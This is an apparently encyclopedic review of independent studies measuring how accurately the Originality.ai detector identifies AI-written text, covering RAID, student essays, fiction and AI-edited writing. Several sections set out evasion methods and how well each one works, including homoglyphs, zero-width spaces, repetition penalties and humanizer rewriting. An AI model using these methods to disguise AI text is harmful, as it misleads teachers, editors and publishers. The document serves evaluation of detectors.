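# Independent tests of how accurately Originality.ai detects AI-written text

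## What the tests measure, and which of them included Originality.ai

An AI detector estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Originality.ai is a company that sells a detector of the same name. Jonathan Gillham, an engineer, founded the company and launched the detector in November 2022, three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company markets it to writers, editors, web publishers, marketing agencies and schools. A user pastes in at least 100 words and gets back a score, with highlights on the sentences that look most like AI. The score comes from a language model that the company's engineers trained on millions of texts known to be human, AI or a mix of the two.

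On its home page, *Accurate AI Detector*, Originality.ai calls its product the most accurate detector in third-party studies. It claims "99%+" accuracy for the versions now on sale, 5.0 and 5.0 Max. It also tells customers not to discipline a student based on a score alone.

The name "Originality.ai" covers a series of models with different error rates. *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* (Gillham, 2026) gives the release history. The main entries are below, with the company's own figures. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI.

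| Released | Model | Claimed accuracy | Claimed false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | 1.1 (beta) | no figure | no figure |
| Apr 2023 | 1.4 | no figure | no figure |
| Aug 2023 | 2.0 Standard | no figure | 2.55% |
| Feb 2024 | 3.0 Turbo | 98.8% on the company's hardest test set | 2.8% |
| Jul 2024 | 1.0.0 Lite | 98% | under 1% |
| Sep 2025 | 3.0.2 Turbo | 99%+ | 1.5% |
| Sep 2025 | 0.0.5 Academic | 99%+ | under 1% |
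| Jul 2026 | 4.0 AI Allowance | 99%+ with 15% AI allowed | no figure |
| Oct 2026 | 5.0 and 5.0 Max | 99%+ | no figure |

The 2.55% false positive rate for 2.0 Standard comes from a company press release that CMSWire carried. It seems inconsistent with the entry for 3.0 Turbo six months later, where the company says false positives improved from 2.9% to 2.8%. Presumably the company tested the two models on different texts.

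For two years the company sold both Turbo and Lite. Turbo was for customers who wanted no AI text, while Lite allowed light AI editing, such as Grammarly's spelling suggestions. If a study from those years names only "Originality.ai", readers can't tell which of the two it tested. The company withdrew 2.0 Standard in 2024. It withdrew Lite, Turbo and Academic in September 2026 and AI Allowance a month later, so any test from before October 2026 concerns a model that customers can no longer buy.

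The kind of text also affects the results. When the research group Epoch AI tested Turbo 3.0.2 in June 2026, the detector flagged 4% of human passages overall as AI-written, but 10% of the fiction. The company claims a rate of 1.5%.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and accuracy

Turning a detector's score into a verdict requires a threshold, the score at or above which a text is labeled "AI-written". A lower threshold catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Originality.ai and three other detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They treat the choice of threshold as the central one for anyone who writes a policy on AI text. They propose first setting the highest tolerable error, for example a false positive rate of 0.5%, and then comparing how well each detector does within that limit.

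Every text in a test falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are AI texts that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are AI texts that it misses. False positives (FP) are human texts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are human texts that it passes. Three measures follow:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

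The detection rate is calculated only from AI texts and the false positive rate only from human ones, so changing the proportion of AI texts in the test set changes overall accuracy but not these two rates.

Researchers use inconsistent terms for their results. The large RAID benchmark of 2024 uses "accuracy" for the detection rate. Jabarian and Imas report the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Medical papers tend to use "sensitivity" for the detection rate and "specificity" for 100% minus the false positive rate. An "accuracy" of 85% in one paper and 97% in another may not measure the same thing.

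The choice of measure can greatly change how accurate a detector appears. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 texts, 100 of them written by AI. A detector with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag 85 of the AI texts and 45 of the 900 human texts. About 65% of those 130 flags would be correct, and the other 35% would be on human writers' work.

If the false positive rate falls to 1% and the detection rate stays the same, the wrong flags drop to 9, and 85 of the 94 flags are correct, about 90%. In practice, the editor would probably lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, which would also reduce the number of detections. The share of flags that are correct is called precision. It matters most to someone who has just received a flagged text, but calculating it requires guessing how much of the pile is AI-written.

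Overall accuracy in the first case is 94%, since the detector gets 85 AI texts and 855 human texts right. A program that labelled every text "human" would score 90% on the same pile and catch no AI text. If the pile is half AI and half human, the detector's overall accuracy falls to 90%, but 94% of its flags are now correct. Gillham's warning to readers, "Don't trust a SINGLE “accuracy” number without additional context," also applies to his own company's 99% figure.

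### A well-known comparison that left Originality.ai out

*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known early comparisons of detectors, did not include Originality.ai. It tested 14 tools: Check For AI, Compilatio, Content at Scale, Crossplag, DetectGPT, Go Winston, GPTZero, the GPT-2 Output Detector, OpenAI's Text Classifier, PlagiarismCheck, Turnitin, Writefull, Writer and ZeroGPT.

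They mention Originality.ai only in their review of earlier work, as one of the tools that Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023) tested in *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, and one of those included in *16 of the best AI and ChatGPT content detectors compared*, a trade article by the marketer Tom Demers in Search Engine Land.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues found 18 candidate tools through social media and Google and dropped six. Two were unavailable, two were browser extensions, one gave no quantifiable result, and one required payment. The paper does not identify the tool that required payment. The researchers later added two commercial tools, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, because the companies supplied logins.

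Nine researchers each contributed six texts, 54 in all:

- an original piece in English that had never been online
- a piece of their own in another language, which they put through DeepL or Google Translate
- two texts straight from ChatGPT
- a ChatGPT text in which they swapped words or reordered sentences by hand
- a ChatGPT text that they reworded with QuillBot, an automatic paraphrasing tool

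The researchers ran every text through every tool between 7 March and 8 May 2023, for a total of 756 tests. On average, the tools correctly classified 96% of the original English pieces and about 20 percentage points fewer of the translated ones. They detected 74% of the unedited ChatGPT texts, 42% of the hand-edited ones and 26% of those paraphrased with QuillBot.

These averages combine several scoring methods. Many of the tools return a percentage, so the researchers had to decide how to score intermediate results. Their strictest method in effect sets the threshold at 80%, a looser one sets it at 60%, and two others give partial credit. By the strictest method, the tools detected only 15% of the paraphrased texts.

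Originality.ai was not among the 14 tools tested, and their results varied too much for any of these figures to serve as an estimate of its accuracy. Content at Scale did not flag a single AI text. Turnitin caught all 18 unedited AI texts if partly correct verdicts count, and it flagged no human-written text. GPTZero wrongly flagged half of the human-written texts (counting the translated ones), but it also caught eight of the nine paraphrased texts when partly correct verdicts are counted, while most tools caught two or three. An average of such varied results is a poor guide even to the tools tested.

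The samples were also small, with nine texts in each category, so a single text changes a tool's score by 11 percentage points. The paper makes it reasonable to suspect that paraphrasing makes detectors less accurate in general, but only tests that included Originality.ai can show whether, and by how much, this is true of it.

In 2024 Weber-Wulff told the news site Gizmodo that the details of Originality.ai's methodology "were not that clear", as Biles (2024) reports. Her comment criticizes the company's disclosure and doesn't include an error rate.

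### Early tests that did include it

Demers's article and the paper by Pegoraro and colleagues both date from the spring of 2023, and they point in opposite directions.

Demers gave 16 detectors three short samples on one topic. He wrote the first himself, had GPT-4 write the second, and had GPT-4 write the third with varied word choice and sentence rhythm, a common way to evade detectors. Originality.ai classified all three correctly with full confidence, and only one other tool, Hive Moderation, came close. Most of the rest classified all three samples as human. Demers, who already used Originality.ai to check freelancers' work, adds that three samples are far too few for firm conclusions about any one tool. A detector that detected half of all AI texts would have a one-in-four chance of detecting both of the AI samples in his test.

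Pegoraro and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, ran a much larger test. They began with 24,322 questions on medicine, finance and general topics, some of them from social platforms, and collected 58,546 human answers and 72,966 from ChatGPT. They then used a language model to measure how similar the human and ChatGPT answers were, and kept the most and least similar, some 13,000 texts or about 10% of the total.

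On this set, Originality.ai had a detection rate of 7.6% and a false positive rate of 5.0% on the human answers. All 20 tools and methods with results did badly, with the best detecting 47.3%, but Originality.ai did much worse than most. Only two had lower detection rates.

A detector that flagged 5% of texts at random would catch 5% of the AI-written ones, so a detection rate of 7.6% is barely better than chance. In the editor's pile of 1,000 texts, the tool would correctly flag about 8 of the 100 AI-written texts and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 others. Only about 14% of its flags would be right, compared with 10% for random flagging. Originality.ai leaves the paper out of *AI Detection Accuracy Studies*, its collection of favourable results.

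The tool may have been better than this result suggests. Pegoraro and colleagues counted an AI text as missed if the detector either called it human or failed to classify it. They note that Originality.ai needed at least 100 words, and answers to questions online are often shorter. They do not report how many texts went unclassified. If there were many, that would have lowered the detection rate without affecting the false positive rate, because their formula for human texts counts only those the detector classified. They also do not state which threshold they applied to Originality.ai's score.

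Fortune (2023) described another early study, which focused on false positives. Originality.ai was one of several detectors that mistook 48% to 76% of writing by non-native English speakers for AI text, compared with 0% to 12% for native speakers. These ranges cover the detectors as a group, so Originality.ai's own rates could fall anywhere within them.

The date of the Darmstadt test also limits what its result shows. Pegoraro and colleagues report accessing the Originality.ai site on 28 March 2023 and do not say which version of the detector they tested. Version 1.4, which the company credits with better detection of ChatGPT, came out in April, so they probably tested version 1.1 or a minor update of it. The company built version 1.1 before ChatGPT was public, to recognise GPT-3 and older models.

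## The RAID benchmark: results on plain, paraphrased and altered text

Ten months after the Darmstadt test, Originality.ai did far better in a much larger one. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 AI models. With thresholds set so that each detector would flag 5% of human texts, Originality.ai caught 85.0% of the unaltered AI texts, the highest share of the 12. Binoculars, a free detector, came second with 79.6%.

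The researchers ran Originality.ai on 24 and 25 January 2024. The company says they tested its 2.0 Standard model, which it has since withdrawn, so the results do not measure the detector's current accuracy.

### How the researchers built the test

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and three other universities created RAID (Robust AI Detection) as a shared set of texts. Most earlier studies had each used their own, which made the results hard to compare.

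RAID began with 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: research abstracts, book summaries, news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers put the title of each text into a short prompt, such as a request for a recipe for the named dish, and gave the prompt to the 11 models. The human and AI texts cover the same subjects, so a detector can't do well just by recognising topics.

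Six of the 11 are chat models, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are trained to follow instructions. Most of the others are base models, which only continue the text they receive, so few people would use one to write an essay or a blog post.

The researchers also varied how the models picked their words. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and it gives every candidate token a score. With "greedy" decoding, the program always takes the token with the highest score. With sampling, it draws one at random, and tokens with higher scores come up more often. For the six models with public weights, the researchers also made versions with a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely if it has already appeared:

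$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(x_i/(T \cdot I_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(x_j/(T \cdot I_j)\right)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $x_i$ is its score, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. $I_i$ is 1.2 if the token has already appeared and 1 if it hasn't. Suppose two tokens both score 6, the temperature is 1, and one of them is already in the text. The repeated token's score drops to 5, so the other token is about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

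This produced 509,014 AI texts. The researchers then made 11 copies of each text and applied a different adversarial edit to each copy, which brought the total to about 6.2 million. Of the 12 detectors, eight were free and four were commercial: Originality.ai, GPTZero, Winston and ZeroGPT.

The researchers set each detector's threshold separately for each of the eight kinds of text, starting at 0.5 and adjusting it until the detector flagged 5% of the human texts. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it gives them an advantage they usually lack in everyday use. An editor who checks recipes, for example, doesn't usually have a set of recipes known to be written by people to use for finding the right threshold.

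### Unaltered text

The detection rates below are for unaltered AI text. The average for each of the two groups of models is the simple mean of the rates above it.

| AI model | Originality.ai | Binoculars | GPTZero | Winston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | 94.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B (chat) | 95.5% | 91.7% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
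| Cohere (chat) | 90.6% | 95.4% | 74.6% | 86.2% |
| MPT-30B (chat) | 76.2% | 70.8% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| **Average, chat models** | 90.9% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| GPT-2 | 99.1% | 68.9% | 38.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3 | 98.2% | 99.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Cohere | 78.9% | 94.8% | 43.9% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 62.3% | 28.9% | 46.1% |
| MPT-30B | 58.1% | 45.2% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| **Average, other models** | 81.1% | 74.1% | 41.3% | 52.0% |
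| **All texts** | 85.0% | 79.6% | 66.5% | 71.0% |

Originality.ai's lead comes entirely from the second group. It came fourth on the chat models, less than two points behind first place. It also came fourth on ChatGPT and on GPT-4, the two models whose text its customers were most likely to see in early 2024. It missed about one in ten GPT-4 texts, while Winston missed about one in eighty.

The company's early focus on GPT-3 and older models may explain why 2.0 Standard did so well on GPT-2. This is a guess, since the company doesn't publish its training data.

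The overall figure also depends on the mix of texts. The benchmark includes four versions of every text from each model with public weights and two from each of the others, so about 71% of the AI texts come from the six models with public weights. A simple average of the detection rates for the 11 models would give Originality.ai 86.4% and Binoculars 83.4%, a gap of three points instead of five.

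The repetition penalty lowered Originality.ai's detection rate more than any change of topic or model. When the researchers sampled text from open-weight base models with the penalty, the rate fell to 51.2%. Among news articles, Originality.ai caught 100% of those generated by ChatGPT with sampling, but only 14% of those generated by the MPT base model with greedy decoding and the penalty.

All the detectors did worse with the penalty, some by as much as 38 points. This may be partly because AI models repeat themselves more than people do. Human texts averaged 7.6 on the researchers' measure of repetitiveness and AI texts averaged 13.7, and the penalty removes some of that difference. Someone who writes in the ChatGPT app can't turn this penalty on, though OpenAI offers programmers a similar setting. The weakness matters more for detecting text from people who run open models themselves,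 for example to fill websites with cheap text.

On a separate set of Python programs, Originality.ai detected only 8.5% of those written by AI. The company sells it as a detector for prose, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy on essays or articles, but the version tested is unsuitable for checking programming homework.

### How much human writing it flagged

The researchers chose thresholds that gave Originality.ai a 5% false positive rate, so RAID can't show that the detector had that rate in normal use. When they applied a single threshold to all eight kinds of text, much as a customer who relies on one threshold would, the detector flagged 13% of the human Wikipedia articles.

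The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the detector flagged human writing at a threshold of 0.5. One table gives a false positive rate of 0.25% at 0.5, while another gives 5.0% at 0.494. Both could be right only if about 700 of the 14,971 human texts scored between the two thresholds. In the May 2024 preprint, Dugan and colleagues also report that they could not get Originality.ai's false positive rate below 0.62%, which conflicts with the 0.25% figure.

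The most likely explanation is that the RAID researchers ran the commercial detectors, which charge by the amount of text, on a sample of about 800 human texts, but divided the errors by all 14,971. If so, 37 wrongly flagged texts would appear as 0.25%, while the true rate would be 37 out of about 800, or roughly 4.6%. That fits well with the 5.0% rate at a slightly lower threshold.

Two other details suggest a sample of this size. GPTZero's detection rates for each pairing of AI model and kind of text are all multiples of a half or a quarter of a percentage point, which is consistent with 100 texts per setting, and 100 human texts of each of the eight kinds would make 800. The floor of 0.62% also matches 5 errors in 800.

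This is an inference from the arithmetic. The paper doesn't mention such an error, and the front page of the RAID code repository carries no correction. If the inference is right, the detector's false positive rate at 0.5 was nearly 20 times the 0.25% in the table and well above the 2.55% that the company claimed for 2.0 Standard, though the company measured its figure on different texts.

A sample of 800 would also make the Wikipedia result less certain. It would mean 13 errors in only 100 articles, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

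### Paraphrasing and other edits

The 11 edits are meant to be like those someone might make to get AI text past a detector, with one try and without knowing which detector the reader will use. The researchers checked the results by eye and limited most edits to a fraction of the possible places, so that a reader wouldn't notice them. The table lists Originality.ai's detection rates for seven edits, again with thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate.

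| Edit | What it does | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.0% |
| Paraphrasing | An AI model rewords the whole text | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | Swaps many words for others of similar meaning | 96.5% |
| Extra spaces | Adds spaces in some of the gaps between words | 84.9% |
| Misspelling | Puts in common spelling mistakes | 78.6% |
| Deleted articles | Removes half of the uses of "a", "an" and "the" | 71.4% |
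| Homoglyphs | Replaces Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 9.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | Inserts invisible characters between the letters | 4.9% |

The other four edits switched to British spelling, added paragraph breaks, changed some capital letters and altered digits. Originality.ai came first on all four.

Paraphrasing and synonym swaps are supposed to hide AI text, but surprisingly, both made it easier to detect. Dugan and colleagues saw the same effect with an old detector based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They suggest that an edit helps a detector when it makes the text more like the detector's training data. The paraphrases came from a language model, DIPPER, and the synonyms from another, BERT, so both edits added AI-chosen words to text that was already AI-written.

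This hypothesis would explain Originality.ai's gains, but the researchers couldn't check it without access to the company's training data. If it is correct, the 96.7% may mainly reflect 2.0 Standard's ability to recognise DIPPER, which produced every paraphrased text in RAID. Results could differ with other paraphrasers. RAID did not include QuillBot, for example, which sharply reduced the detection rates of the tools that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested.

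The two character edits worked for a simpler reason, which is that the detector no longer received ordinary English words. A computer stores each letter as a number, and the Cyrillic "е" has a different number from the Latin "e", although they look identical on the screen. Zero-width spaces break words up. With zero-width spaces in the text, Originality.ai flagged 4.9% of AI texts, about the same as the 5% of human texts it flagged, so its score did not help distinguish the two.

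Detectors can avoid this failure. GPTZero's detection rate fell only from 66.5% to 66.2% with homoglyphs. A program can turn look-alike letters back into Latin ones and remove invisible characters before it scores a text. It could also warn the user about them, since an English essay full of Cyrillic letters is suspicious in itself.

RAID probably understates how easily a determined person could evade detection. The researchers allowed only one attempt, whereas anyone with an Originality.ai account can check a draft, change it and check it again until the score falls.

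### The company's reply

In *Originality.ai is the Most Accurate AI Detector According to an Extensive Study*, Gillham (2024) calls RAID "the best study by far" on whether detectors work. He reports that Originality.ai ranked first overall but failed on homoglyphs and zero-width spaces.

His count of Originality.ai's results is slightly wrong. He writes that it came first on 9 of the 11 edits, came second on one and did poorly on two, which adds up to 12. In the paper's full results, it came first on eight, or nine if unaltered text counts as an edit. It came second on text with the articles ("a", "an" and "the") deleted, where it detected 71.4% and Binoculars detected 74.3%. On misspelled text, it beat Binoculars by less than a percentage point.

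He also has several objections to the design, the first being that RAID contains "essentially no web content", the kind of text on which the company trains its detector. RAID does include Reddit posts, recipes and film reviews, which all come from websites, so he presumably means articles and marketing copy. The objection is reasonable because error rates vary with the kind of text, but it doesn't show that the detector would have done better on marketing copy.

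Gillham adds that the company released 3.0 Turbo a month after the researchers ran their test, and that he expects it to beat 2.0 Standard. He gives no RAID results for it.

Gillham objects to the single 5% limit because customers differ. Some need very few false positives, while others will accept more of them to catch almost all AI text. He asks for fuller results, including the counts of right and wrong verdicts. Dugan and colleagues do plot detection rates across a range of false positive rates, and Binoculars did best at the low end. Gillham says his detector led until the false positive rate fell to nearly 1%, and he presents the company's Lite model, then still in training, as the answer. The 5% limit was therefore fairly favourable to 2.0 Standard.

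He also notes that RAID has no human writing with AI edits, a gap that later tests have begun to fill.

Gillham promises to fix how the detector handles both character edits and expects this to be easy. He says it had not been a priority because the company's main customers publish on the web, where search engines would misread the altered text. That makes sense for web publishers but doesn't help teachers, because a student's essay doesn't need to be readable by search engines.

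The article does not mention that Dugan and colleagues conclude that detectors are not yet robust enough for high-stakes use, or that they oppose using detectors to discipline or punish anyone.

### The leaderboard

The researchers also set up a public leaderboard so that companies could keep testing new versions. Originality.ai joined early. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Pappas, 2024), an article from Penn's engineering school, Dugan says that the company contacted his team, entered its detector and was using RAID to find and fix weaknesses.

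A place on the leaderboard is weaker evidence than the original test because the company chooses which model to enter and runs it itself. The texts and the scoring are still independent. Entrants upload their detectors' scores for about 670,000 texts, and a program compares these with labels that the researchers keep secret.

Entrants can also train on the rest of RAID, whose labels are public. The leaderboard lists detectors trained this way separately, but it relies on entrants to disclose the training. Training on RAID makes a large difference. In a 2025 competition, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, nine teams submitted 23 detectors after training on the same kinds of text and the same AI models as the test. Several detected over 99% of the AI texts at a 5% false positive rate. A score that high may show only that a detector has learned RAID's particular models and topics, most of which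 are now years old. Dugan and colleagues had warned that this would happen to any public benchmark.

Other companies now also advertise their RAID results. GPTZero claims to detect 95.7% of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%. In January 2024, the researchers measured 66.5% for GPTZero at a false positive rate of 5%. Grammarly (2026) announced in February that it ranked first. If so, Originality.ai was second at best by then, but its current rank is unclear.

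It is also unclear whether the company has fixed its detector's weakness to the two character edits. The leaderboard's texts include both, so results for a current model would help show whether it has. There seems to be no published outside test of this. Epoch AI's 2026 test of Turbo 3.0.2 used AI text from simple prompts and AI imitations of particular authors, but no text with altered characters.

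## Later tests: newer AI models, student essays and AI-edited writing

All the AI text in RAID came from models released in 2023 or earlier. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas tested Originality.ai on four newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Originality.ai detected at least 99% of each model's texts when they set thresholds to allow a 5% false positive rate, compared with 85.0% in RAID at the same rate. But at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

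### Newer AI models

Jabarian and Imas began with 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Each of the four models then wrote a counterpart to every human text, on the same topic and of about the same length.

They tested the Turbo model. Their paper came out in September 2025, the month in which the company released Turbo 3.0.2, so they probably used an earlier version. These are its detection rates at a threshold of 0.5 and at thresholds that allow three different false positive rates:

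| AI model | Threshold of 0.5 | 0.5% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.9% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 62.7% | 77.0% | 86.3% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.2% | 90.4% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged only 0.1% of the human texts, or about two, far below the 2.8% that the company claimed for 3.0 Turbo. This threshold also explains the low detection rates, since a lower one would have caught much more AI text with few additional false positives.

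Most of the misses seem to be fiction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts scored on average only 0.42 higher than the human ones, which suggests that more than half of them fell below 0.5. Yet with a threshold of 0.003, the detector separated the two almost perfectly, catching 99.8% of Claude Opus 4's excerpts and flagging 0.25% of the human ones. An editor would naturally take a short story that scored 0.02 for human writing, but almost no human fiction in this test scored that high.

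The other two commercial detectors in the comparison did better at 0.5. Pangram flagged no human texts and missed at most 2.7% of any model's texts. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed at most 2.9%.

Jabarian and Imas place Originality.ai and GPTZero together in a second tier behind Pangram. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero's false positive rate was about six times Originality.ai's. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each kind of text, Originality.ai had the lower rate on four of the six kinds. These results don't support their recommendation of GPTZero over Originality.ai for anyone who mainly wants to avoid false positives.

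### Short texts and humanizers

For each kind of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. They measured the results on the same texts, so the rates below are close to the best that this version could do. The ranges cover the four AI models. The last column gives the detection rate for AI texts rewritten by StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program designed to make detectors miss AI text.

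| Kind of text | Average length (human texts) | Best threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | After StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0.003 | 0.3% | 99.4–100% | 95.9–97.6% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0.72 | 0.1% | 100% | 90.1–95.3% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.43 | 0.3% | 99.0–100% | 92.6–95.6% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0.01 | 0% | 97.9–100% | 95.9–97.7% |
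| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.33 | 2.2% | 95.5–100% | 79.3–96.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.35 | 1.7% | 98.4–100% | 91.1–95.9% |

The detector flagged about 2% of the human-written reviews as AI, compared with 0.3% or less of the longer human-written texts. The review samples are small, though. The detection rates for restaurant reviews imply that the detector scored only about 70 reviews per model, so a 4% miss rate means about three reviews. It scored some texts under 50 words and rejected others as too short, and Jabarian and Imas left it out of that part of the comparison.

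Rewriting the texts with StealthGPT lowered Originality.ai's detection rate by a few percentage points for most kinds of text. Originality.ai did worst on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, missing about one in five. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten texts, depending on the model and the kind of text, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

Jabarian and Imas don't say which thresholds they used for the rewritten texts, which limits how far these results apply to an ordinary customer. The high rates for novels suggest that they used the best thresholds, which a customer wouldn't know. The results are also limited because they tried only one humanizer, with its default settings.

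Humanizers can also make the writing worse. In one example in the paper, StealthGPT added a 2017 recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that the original text does not mention. In another, it produced sentences that make little sense.

### Fiction

A more recent comparison also found that Originality.ai was weakest on fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined why chat models write in such a recognisable style and, as part of that work, tested seven detectors. The AI texts came from eight small open-weight chat models (14 billion parameters or fewer). The threshold for the three commercial detectors was 0.5. The table gives their overall accuracy.

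| Detector | College essays | News | Opinion pieces | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 98.2% |
| GPTZero | 99.4% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Originality.ai | 95.0% | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.6% | 89.7% |

The averages also include scientific abstracts, but these hardly affect the ranking. They apparently came from only one of the eight models, since the averages can't be reproduced otherwise. Fiction affects the ranking a great deal, and without it Originality.ai averaged 96.1% and GPTZero 93.5% on the other three kinds of text in the table.

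Anand and colleagues write that Originality.ai caught more AI text than other detectors but also flagged more human text, which they call a bias toward classifying text as AI. They give no figures for either rate. If human and AI stories counted equally, the detector's 71.6% accuracy on fiction means that its false positive rate and miss rate add up to about 57%. If the bias also holds for fiction, it flagged more than a quarter of the human stories.

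Jabarian and Imas found the opposite, with the detector flagging almost no human novels and missing many AI ones. The choice of human texts may explain part of the difference. Jabarian and Imas took theirs from novels published before 2000 on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, and old prose may be easy to tell apart from a modern chat model's. Anand and colleagues used stories people posted on Reddit in the 2010s.

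Originality.ai may also have made later versions more likely to flag fiction, which would catch more AI stories but wrongly flag more human ones. This is a guess, since Anand and colleagues don't name the version they tested, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's test, where Turbo 3.0.2 flagged 10% of human fiction.

### Student essays

Originality.ai's 95.0% accuracy on college essays is fairly good, though both competitors did better. If human and AI essays counted equally, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 10%, and a teacher would want to know how much of that comes from false positives.

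A study at Arizona State University, *Using aggregated AI detector outcomes to eliminate false-positives in STEM-student writing*, reports error rates separately for human and AI essays. According to Gillham's summary, *Eliminating False-Positives in STEM-Student Writing*, 174 undergraduates in an anatomy and physiology course each handed in one essay of their own and one written by AI. The researchers ran 99 of these essays through four detectors. Originality.ai flagged 1 of the 50 human essays and missed 1 of the 49 AI essays. GPTZero also flagged one human essay but missed about 10% of the AI essays. Copyleaks flagged no human essays and missed about 6% of the AI essays. DetectGPT, an older method, did much worse on both measures.

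One wrong flag in 50 is a rate of 2%, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The usual 95% interval runs between two limits. The upper limit is the false positive rate $p$ at which a test of 50 essays would produce one wrong flag or none only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{50} + 50p(1-p)^{49} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 10.7\%$$

The lower limit is the rate at which a test would produce at least one wrong flag only 2.5% of the time:

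$$1-(1-p)^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.05\%$$

Originality.ai's true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. A teacher checking 200 honest essays could therefore see anywhere from probably no wrong flags to about 20. Copyleaks had no wrong flags in 50, which by the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%, so the study can't show which of the two is safer for students.

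The essays were also very alike, each answering the same question about the plasma membrane in about 150 words. The detector could perform quite differently on a 2,000-word history essay.

### Human writing with AI edits

The most common use of AI in essays and papers may be to correct or polish a draft that a person has written. None of these tests covers that use, but two other studies have tested Originality.ai on such text.

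Chemaya and Martin (2024), in *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, had GPT-3.5 edit 2,716 abstracts published in *Management Science* between January 2013 and September 2023. Each abstract was edited in several ways. The simplest instruction was to correct the grammar, and a stronger one was to rewrite the paragraph in academic language. They then ran the originals and the edited versions through Originality.ai. The dates suggest that they used 2.0 Standard, the version tested in RAID.

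The original abstracts scored much lower than the edited ones, so the detector was good at identifying whether GPT-3.5 had edited a text, but it was much worse at identifying how much GPT-3.5 had changed. Among both the grammar-corrected and the rewritten abstracts, at least a quarter in each group scored close to the maximum. The rewritten versions tended to score higher, but for 24% of the abstracts the grammar-corrected version did.

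The scores depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In the main test, Chemaya and Martin asked GPT-3.5 for a corrected version "in one paragraph". When they dropped that phrase, the scores of the grammar-corrected abstracts fell sharply, though the top tenth still scored high. Chemaya and Martin note that asking for a new "version" may have led GPT-3.5 to rewrite more than it needed to. They suggest that authors ask ChatGPT to point out errors and then correct them by hand.

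In the second study, *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 human-written Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier and had ten AI models write 400 more. They had to paste texts into the commercial detectors by hand, so they tested these detectors on only 100 of the human articles. Originality.ai had an overall accuracy of 96%. It caught all the AI articles and flagged 8% of the human ones, the best result of the four commercial detectors. With 100 human articles, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

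The researchers then asked the ten AI models to polish the human articles without changing the meaning, at settings from 10% to 75%. Originality.ai flagged 88% of the articles polished by Mistral or Gemma-3 at the 10% setting.

The models did not keep to the settings, however. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and the polished text as the number of distinct words in both, divided by the number of distinct words in either. If a model replaces a share $r$ of the words and the number of distinct words stays the same, the overlap $J$ is

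$$J = \frac{1-r}{1+r}, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{1-J}{1+J}$$

Replacing one word in ten should therefore leave an overlap of 82%. Mistral's overlap averaged 65%, which suggests that it replaced about 21% of the words. Gemma-3's averaged 45%, which suggests about 38%. The table gives this rough estimate for all ten models.
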